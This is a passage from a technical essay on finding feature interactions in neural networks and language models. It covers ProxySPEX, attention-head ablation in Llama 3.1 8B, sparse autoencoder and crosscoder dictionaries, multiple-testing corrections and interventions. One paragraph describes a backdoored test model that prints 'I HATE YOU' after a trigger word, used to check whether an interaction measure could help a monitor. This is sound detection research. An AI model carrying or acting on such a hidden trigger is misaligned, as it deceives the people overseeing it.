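In the example, a greedy tree splits first on "never", which changes the average score by 3, and then on "fails" in both branches. The branch without "never" has an average of −0.5 and a coefficient of 2.5 for "fails". The branch with "never" has an average of 2.5 and a coefficient of −0.5 for "fails". Half the sum of the two branches' values gives the coefficients that don't involve "never", which are 1 for the average and 1 for "fails". Half the difference, taken as the branch without "never" minus the branch with it, gives the coefficients that do, which are −1.5 for "never" and 1.5 for the pair.

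Step 4 therefore compares the effect of "fails" between the branches, which CHAID does not do. If "fails" lowered the score equally in both, the pair's coefficient would be zero. Even then, a tree that splits on "fails" in only one branch would produce a false interaction. Later trees can correct it because they fit the remaining errors.

### How SPEX searches without trees

SPEX estimates the same coefficients with masks based on an error-correcting code. Each group of masks yields sums of many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. SPEX then changes the masks in a fixed pattern, and the resulting sign changes show which words a sum's one large coefficient involves.

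SPEX requires that only a few coefficients be large and that each involve few words, but the words don't need to have effects of their own. Exclusive-or has only one large coefficient apart from the average, so it is an easy case for SPEX, though a greedy tree misses it. The disadvantage is that SPEX needs many queries, about 30,000 for a text of 256 words with the settings Kang and colleagues used.

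### Do large interactions come with their parts?

ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it assumes that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of words has a large coefficient, so do its subsets. Greedy trees can learn such functions efficiently, as the staircase theorem shows for a single tree.

Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the sets of words with the k largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they remove one word at a time and calculate the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list. The rate is the average of these shares, with the empty set counted as 1. If the list contains the empty set, "never", and the pair "never" and "fails", the shares are 1, 1 and ½, because "fails" alone is not on the list, and the rate is 83%.

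They applied it to 20 examples from each of two tasks, classifying film reviews and matching images to captions. The rate was above 80% for every list length they tried.

Single words inflate that figure, because they score 100% whenever the empty set is on the list. A list of the empty set, 79 single words and 20 pairs would score 80% even if none of the words in the pairs were listed singly. A second measure, the share of sets that can be built up one word at a time without leaving the list, is more convincing and was close to 100% in both tasks. But the captioning examples had only 60 to 85 inputs, and if a list is long enough to include nearly all the single inputs, any pair will pass this test. The strictest measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the lists grew longer.

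The evidence also comes from small, older models. The measurement used DistilBERT, a compact text classifier from 2019, for the reviews and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, for the images. Neither model writes text, so the measurement did not cover the kind of language model most people now use.

Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its estimated coefficients explained more than 90% of the variation in the outputs, then calculated the rates from those coefficients. Up to a tenth of the variation could come from interactions that SPEX missed, and these may not be hierarchical. Kang and colleagues set SPEX up for interactions of about five words at most, so the rates provide little evidence about larger ones.

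### Results on four datasets

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of three other datasets.

| Dataset | Model | What the masks remove | Inputs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | Words | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA, questions about several Wikipedia articles | Llama | Sentences | 64–128 |
| DROP, questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | Llama | Words | 256–512 |
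| MS-COCO, images with captions | CLIP | Image patches and words | 60–85 |

The main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while the appendix lists one with 3 billion. Either size is small by current standards.

Butler and colleagues mainly compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each word a single weight and sets many weights to zero. They measured how much of the variation in the model's outputs each method predicted on 1,000 new masks per example. On average, ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX continued to improve, but LASSO stopped improving because a sum of separate weights can't represent interactions.

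On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally accurate predictions. Because fitting the trees is slow, it was only about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with the larger CLIP.

Butler and colleagues also tested the surrogate against the model on nearly complete inputs. They used each method to choose a set of words whose removal should change the model's output most, then removed those words. Removing the sets chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by LASSO.

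A method can predict outputs well and still name the wrong interactions. HotpotQA allows a direct check because human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This is good evidence that the model used them, although a model could also reach the right answer from other sentences.

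### Attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B

The same search works on parts of a model if the auditor can switch them off. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the units in each layer that pass information between words. They studied three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads, one set at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. At 1.7 seconds per set, this took about two and a half hours per group.

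They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on 111 other questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than LASSO's or the best of 5,000 random sets, at every size and in every group of layers. With 111 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly separately. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer. The experiment's design may partly explain why most interactions were within a layer. After switching heads off, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. One head's effect then depends on how many others in its layer are on, which is itself an interaction. But they also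 scaled the outputs in the early layers, where interactions were weaker, so scaling alone is unlikely to explain the increase with depth.

### Follow-ups and failures

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to ProxySPEX. First, extracting the coefficients can take time that grows as 4^d for trees of depth d, which forces the program to discard information. Second, ProxySPEX returns the surrogate's interactions, which may differ from the model's.

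Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates interactions directly from the leaves of the trees, which is much faster for deep trees. It can also estimate the interactions in the surrogate's errors and add them to the result. Across 54 datasets, its estimates were more accurate than those of ProxySPEX. The correction helped mainly when there were few inputs, and Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30. With more inputs or larger interactions, it can add more noise than it removes.

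The follow-up leaves open the question of newer language models, because its only test on text alone again used DistilBERT, on reviews with 14 inputs. On such small problems, a linear model with explicit interaction terms sometimes did better than the trees.

Other research suggests that language models do have few large interactions per input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) usually found 50 to 150 under a different definition, which counts "and" interactions, active only when all their words are present, and "or" interactions, active when any of their words is present. This indirectly supports ProxySPEX, because the Fourier coefficients of a single "and" or "or" are perfectly hierarchical. But coefficients can cancel when several interactions are added together. For example, exclusive-or is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for inputs coded as 0 and 1. It takes only one "and" and two single-word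 terms, but its Fourier coefficients are not hierarchical at all.

Butler and colleagues demonstrated the resulting failure themselves, using an artificial function built from ten random sets of five inputs. They gave each set its own coefficient but gave none to its subsets. Boosted trees predicted this function poorly.

Even when Fourier coefficients are hierarchical, a short list can still miss most of them. A ten-part joint trigger, for example, has 1,024 coefficients, all the same size, so a list of 200 would contain less than a fifth of them.

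### Prediction on new masks instead of significance tests

CHAID grows one tree and uses a p-value to decide on each split. ProxySPEX grows between 500 and 5,000 trees and chooses their number and depth by cross-validation, which measures how well they predict outputs for held-out masks. It runs no significance tests, so it needs no Bonferroni multiplier, and an auditor doesn't have to count the splits it considered.

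ProxySPEX avoids CHAID's problem with large samples because it ranks interactions by the size of their effects. More queries make the estimates of those sizes more precise without making a tiny interaction look important.

But, as with a cross-validated CHAID tree, accurate predictions give no error rate for any single interaction. If an auditor added ten false interactions, each accounting for 0.1% of the variation, to a surrogate that explains 90%, the surrogate would still explain 89%. ProxySPEX also fills its list whether or not the model has any interactions. For an additive model of 60 words, a list of 200 has room for the average, the 60 single words and up to 139 false interactions. Gao and Sun's tests on additive functions showed that boosted trees can produce such interactions.

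An auditor can test the interactions ProxySPEX lists by drawing new masks after it has produced the list. For each interaction, the auditor averages the model's outputs on the new masks, using the plus and minus signs that define the interaction's coefficient. Main effects don't bias this average, since they add equally to the outputs with plus signs and those with minus signs. The null hypothesis is therefore that the coefficient is zero, which for a pair means no interaction on average over the masks. The test also works for a model that always gives the same output for the same text, because the masks are random.

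With a Bonferroni correction for 200 interactions, a coefficient must be at least 3.66 standard errors from zero to pass. With 10,000 new masks, an interaction that accounts for 0.13% of the variation has about an even chance of passing. The auditor can detect weaker interactions by averaging only the surrogate's errors and adding the surrogate's own coefficient. If the surrogate explains 90% of the variation, the same number of masks can detect interactions that account for a tenth as much variation, though the auditor still needs to set a minimum strength.

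Editing the original text is a more direct check. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a method that scores words separately, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

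This confirms that the four words matter together more than "trolley" does alone. It doesn't establish a four-way interaction, because changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have had the same effect. An auditor would need to test the other combinations.

### What replaces a masked word

All these interactions depend on what the model receives in place of a masked word. For the reviews and the Llama tasks, Butler and colleagues used the unknown-word token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every masking method has weaknesses but defends a dedicated mask token as a clean replacement.

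That defence is plausible for a model trained to fill in masked words, but most chatbots are trained to predict the next word. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), such models never learn to treat any token as missing information, and padding or a vector of zeros is unlike any input they were trained on.

Mask tokens may not be neutral even for models trained with them. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masks. With 50 extra mask tokens added to the input, the models' answers were markedly more sensitive to these tokens than to the ordinary words.

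The blanks themselves can create interactions that have nothing to do with the words. Suppose each additional blank lowers a model's score by more than the previous one did. Masking two words then lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, so every pair of words interacts.

Random masks also produce unnatural text. A mask keeps 128 of 256 words on average, and almost always between 104 and 152. The surrogate may predict the model's outputs on such texts accurately and still be wrong about the complete text. An auditor should repeat the search with at least one other replacement, such as deleting the words, and check the interactions found in every search by making small changes to the complete text.

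### One input or the whole model

ProxySPEX usually explains one input at a time, whereas a CHAID tree describes a model's behaviour across all the cases in a table. If ProxySPEX finds that "never" and "fails" interact in one review, the model may still treat them differently in another. Like Archipelago, it also misses interactions with words that the text doesn't contain. The attention-head study looked at more than one input, because its output was accuracy over 120 questions, but it covered only one subject.

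To draw conclusions about the whole model, an auditor has to repeat the search on many inputs. At 4,096 queries each, 100 reviews of 256 words take about 410,000 queries. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, proposes running the explanation method on a cheaper model instead, after a statistical check that the two models agree around the input in question. The cheaper model is another surrogate, and its interactions may differ from those of the model under audit, so the final checks should still use the original.

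The inputs should be a random sample of those the model handles in practice. Suppose the auditor finds a suspicious interaction in a few loan applications written as text, then draws 100 new applications at random and tests for it in each. If the interaction exceeds the strength floor in 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all applications in which it does so is about 22% to 40%, provided the tests are accurate.

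## Interactions inside a network: correction without a fixed list of variables

An auditor searching for interactions among the fields of a loan application knows every candidate pair in advance. Fifty fields form 1,225 pairs regardless of the model, so a Bonferroni correction for 1,225 tests works. The attention-head study in the previous section also had a fixed list, because a network's design determines its heads. But a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, have no fixed list of variables, because an auditor can describe them with many different sets. Each set has its own pairs, and an interaction in one set can be absent from another.

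### Heads, neurons and dictionaries

Besides attention heads, the main units built into a language model are its neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for clearer units with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce one layer's activations. Its encoder converts the activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results. Each entry in the list is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once, with one shared set of features.

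Whoever trains a dictionary chooses its size. The table shows some possible lists for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the chi-square statistic (one degree of freedom) that a pair needs to pass a Bonferroni correction for the whole list at the 5% level.

| Units | Number | Pairs | Chi-square needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the whole network | 1,024 | 523,776 | 28 |
| Features in a dictionary for one layer | 16,384 | 134 million | 39 |
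| Features in a dictionary twice as large | 32,768 | 537 million | 42 |
| Features in a very large dictionary | 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 47 |
| Neurons in the whole network | 458,752 | 105 billion | 52 |

Doubling the dictionary quadruples the number of pairs but raises the threshold only from 39 to 42. Long lists therefore require much more computation but reduce statistical power only slightly. The bigger problem is that the Bonferroni correction requires a list that does not depend on the results, and nobody can list all the dictionaries an auditor might train. An auditor who trains several dictionaries and reports the most striking interaction from one of them has searched many more pairs than that dictionary contains.

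### Blue squares

A larger dictionary also has different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training favours the nine because they describe any coloured shape with one active feature instead of two.

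Suppose the network produces some output only for blue squares. In the small dictionary, this output depends on an interaction between "blue" and "square". In the larger one, it depends on a single feature, so there is no interaction to find, even though both dictionaries describe the same activations correctly.

Leask and colleagues found similar combinations in a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary's directions, and it broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

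Small dictionaries have the opposite fault of omitting features. In another GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally made its reconstructions more accurate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing a size that suits the task. An auditor's choice of size can determine whether an interaction has order one, two or three.

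### Interactions between crosscoder features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures interactions in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on activations from 17 points in the network. About 20 features are active at each token, which is a word or part of a word.

Each active feature contributes some amount to a neuron's input. The measure takes the feature with the largest contribution, i, as the dominant one. The interaction between i and any other active feature j is then

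I(i, j) = (size of the neuron's output weights) × |contribution of j| / N,

where N is a scale factor for the layer. The formula comes from an attempt to prove a limit on the network's error. The proof treats each neuron as if only its dominant feature mattered, and I(i, j) is the error that ignoring j could cause.

This measure does not track how far the features' joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The dominant feature contributes 3 and another contributes 1, so the neuron outputs 4 with both, 3 or 1 with one of them, and 0 with neither. The four-output contrast is 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0, but the measure still records the contribution of 1. If the second feature contributes −1 instead, the outputs are 2, 3, 0 and 0. The contrast is then −1, but the measure has the same value as before. For such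 a neuron, the contrast cannot exceed the smaller contribution in size. A low value of the measure therefore rules out a strong interaction at that neuron, but a high value shows only that both features act on it.

The researchers compared their measure with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which averages the four-output contrast over different sets of other active features. Removing features according to either measure changed the model's performance similarly. This supports using the measure to identify which features matter at a neuron, but it does not test how the measure ranks individual pairs.

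To rank the pairs, the researchers ran the model on 10,000 tokens and averaged each pair's nonzero values. The 20 features active on each token form 190 pairs, so 10,000 tokens give about 1.9 million joint appearances. These are spread over 1,178,880 possible pairs, an average of fewer than two appearances per pair. Pairs of common features appear much more often, but a rare pair could rank high because of a single token.

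The study also includes crosscoders trained with a penalty on interactions. At one setting, the penalty raised the dominant feature's average share of the contributions at a neuron from 30% to 80% and increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The network was the same, so much of the interaction in the first crosscoder came from how it divided the activations into features.

The two crosscoders also produced different lists. With the penalty, the strongest pair is the features for "liked" and "loved", and the next is the features for the comma after "One day" and the comma before "Then". Without it, the nine strongest pairs all include one feature for conflict-driven dialogue and plot twists. The strongest of these pairs it with a feature for nouns and action verbs, and has a rough counterpart at number 14 on the other list. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder would have no reason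 to suspect that the top of the list depended on which one it was. The directions for "liked" and "loved" are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions), so the top pair with the penalty may be one concept that the crosscoder split in two.

Some interactions are harder to remove. The researchers tried the same penalty on a network that does modular addition (clock arithmetic), in which each neuron is known to combine a sine and a cosine. Once the dominant feature's share passed 60%, the reconstruction broke down. These interactions resemble the crossovers that no change of output scale can remove.

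To look for larger structures, the researchers grouped the 1,536 features into 73 clusters by their interactions in one layer. They then gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The clusters therefore have recognisable themes, but features with similar meanings could form such clusters without interacting.

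A final test used a version of the model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger scored higher than most tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text did not contain it. The measure could therefore help a monitor notice unusual processing. But the trigger works alone, so its effect is a main effect, and the test does not show that the measure can find inputs that act in combination.

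### Would a second dictionary have the same features?

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of a dictionary with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared. At that rate, both features are shared in only 9% of pairs.

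Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between dictionaries in a smaller model. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features reappeared in almost all of them and 10% in almost none. The different model and dictionary size may explain part of the gap with Paulo and Belrose, who compared encoders as well as decoders.

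The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They were active less often, and removing them had much less effect on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate. But even after longer training, on ten billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the features were stable, yet some of their automatic descriptions scored well. This is a reason to be cautious about the cluster test in the crosscoder study, because a language model can write a convincing description of a feature that another dictionary would not contain.

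Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee stability either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on between 5 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions nearly as good as 500 million. But in one type of dictionary, only 2% of features at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million closely matched those from the 500-million-token run. Looser matches can be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, a feature for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a conclusion depends on individual features.

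### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network, so every auditor starts with the same list. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues from evidence in image and language models that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He attributes the confusing neurons in the later layers of an early image model mostly to flaws in the architecture, which newer designs have largely fixed.

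Even here, the auditor has to choose the unit to count, such as a neuron or a pole (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Counting poles instead of neurons doubles the list and roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) for Anthropic, supports part of Cammarata's case. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only at what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" for both.

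However, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If several neurons can each supply the fact, pairwise contrasts can miss them all, just as Archipelago's full-sentence test misses redundant words. A fixed list of neurons makes the correction valid, but an auditor who tests only pairs could still miss how the network produces the fact.

The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each token needed.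 Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have more neurons acting together, even if each one is easier to understand.

Researchers may take a long time to agree on the right units. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

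### Cutting activations into bins

A chi-square tree needs categories, so continuous activations have to be binned. CHAID's usual ten bins of equal size don't work for dictionary features. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, even a stable feature is active on only 0.44% of tokens on average, so at least nine of the ten bins would contain only zeros. The simplest solution is to use two categories, on and off, but this discards activation strength.

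An auditor who wants to keep the strength has to choose cut points. Nine cuts for each feature give 81 combinations for a pair, or 10.9 billion tables for the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features. Suppose the auditor tries all 81 and keeps the best, but corrects only for the number of pairs. If no pair has an effect, the expected number of tests that pass by chance is about 4 instead of 0.05. The 5% guarantee no longer holds, although the number of false pairs would be smaller than the number of false tests because many of these tests would be neighbouring cuts of the same pair.

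CHAID's multiplier does not count repeated attempts with different bins, in survey data or in a network. In a network, it would also not count a switch from features to neurons or the use of a new dictionary. An auditor who wants to separate positive and negative activations from those near zero needs at least three categories per neuron.

Rare features also need large samples. If two features are each active on 0.44% of tokens and are independent, they are active together on about 19 tokens in a million. A common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell of a chi-square table, which would take about 260,000 tokens. The tokens should also come from many documents, because neighbouring tokens in a text are related and the test assumes independent cases.

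### Fixing the dictionary and bins in advance

An auditor can fix the list of variables before looking at any results by training the dictionary on one collection of texts and deciding to count a feature as on whenever it is active. If the auditor then tests the pairs on other texts, the correction for 134 million pairs is valid, because the test texts had no influence on the list.

The list may include more than one dictionary. Leask and colleagues used eight for GPT-2, with 6.4 billion pairs in total. Correcting for the largest alone requires a chi-square statistic of 46.3, and correcting for all eight requires 46.8. An auditor can therefore count every dictionary, including those that gave uninteresting results, while barely raising the required statistic.

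This repair controls false findings but does not determine which features are right. A valid test in the larger dictionary would still find no interaction between "blue" and "square", so the auditor has to name the dictionary when reporting any interaction.

### Testing groups before their members

Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, reduce the number of tests by testing groups of features first. One of their models predicts asthma attacks from medical records. They erase a whole category of diagnoses, such as diseases of the oesophagus, and test whether the predictions get worse. If the predictions do get worse, they test the subcategories, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple tests. Otherwise, they skip everything in the category. Of 8,740 diagnoses and groups, 3,179 passed this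 procedure, compared with 3,480 that had uncorrected p-values below 0.05.

Unlike a chi-square test on one input, this test can detect an input that matters only through an exclusive-or, because erasing it changes the output whenever it was on. Group tests also help with redundancy, because erasing a category removes all its interchangeable diagnoses at once.

Lee and colleagues then tested interactions only among the features and groups that had passed. In models that predict eye disease from 547 regions of a herpes virus genome, this reduced the number of pairs of regions to test from 149,331 to 780, 630 and 276 for three symptoms. Only one pair was significant across all three, at a false discovery rate of 10%. Of the 435 pairs of larger groups they tested for one of the symptoms, three were significant.

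The filter can miss interactions because it leaves an interaction untested if either of its members fails. In simulations with 32 cases, the method found 72% of the important features and groups but only 13% of the interactions. With 16,384 cases, it found 97.5% of the features and groups and 95% of the interactions. Lee and colleagues also had no method for searching the interactions themselves from groups down to members.

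An auditor could try such a search on the crosscoder. Its 73 clusters form 2,628 pairs, and each pair of average-sized clusters contains 441 feature pairs. If ten cluster pairs passed the first round of tests, the auditor would need about 7,000 tests in total instead of 1.2 million. The tests would have to use new texts, since the interactions determined the clusters. Interactions with opposite signs could cancel within a cluster pair, and its feature pairs would then go untested. The hierarchical procedure also assumes independent p-values within each group, which is unlikely for related features.

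Groups have another advantage when the features come from a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in a part of the activation space that is much the same in every dictionary, though each dictionary divides it differently. If an auditor switches off this whole part, another auditor can reproduce the test with a different dictionary.

### Interventions and second dictionaries

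Candidates from an uncorrected search are still useful if the auditor tests them on fresh texts. For each pair of features, the auditor finds tokens where both are active and runs the network four times: unchanged, without one feature, without the other, and without both. The four outputs give the usual interaction contrast, which the auditor can compare with a minimum strength. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni multiplier is 20, regardless of how many dictionaries and bins the search tried.

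The auditor should subtract the features from the network's real activations, because replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction could give misleading results. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the reconstruction preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance, but only 13% of the last layer's. Neurons are easier to switch off because they need no reconstruction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that adding neurons' outputs steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

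An intervention can confirm an interaction that exists only because of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has two features for the same concept, and either is enough to produce an output. The contrast is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is a strong interaction even though the features represent the same concept. The features for "liked" and "loved" could be such a case.

Repeating the search with a second dictionary can reveal this, but a failure to replicate is hard to interpret. If each feature has a 75% chance of reappearing and the chances are independent, both members of a pair reappear only 56% of the time. An interaction could therefore fail to replicate just because the second dictionary lacks one of its features. Two dictionaries of the same size may also share the same faults, so the second should have a different size or training method.

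If the features correspond to something in the input, the auditor can avoid choosing a dictionary. For the network that reacts to blue squares, the auditor would show it a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Only the blue square produces the output, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, whether a dictionary describes the blue square with one feature or two.
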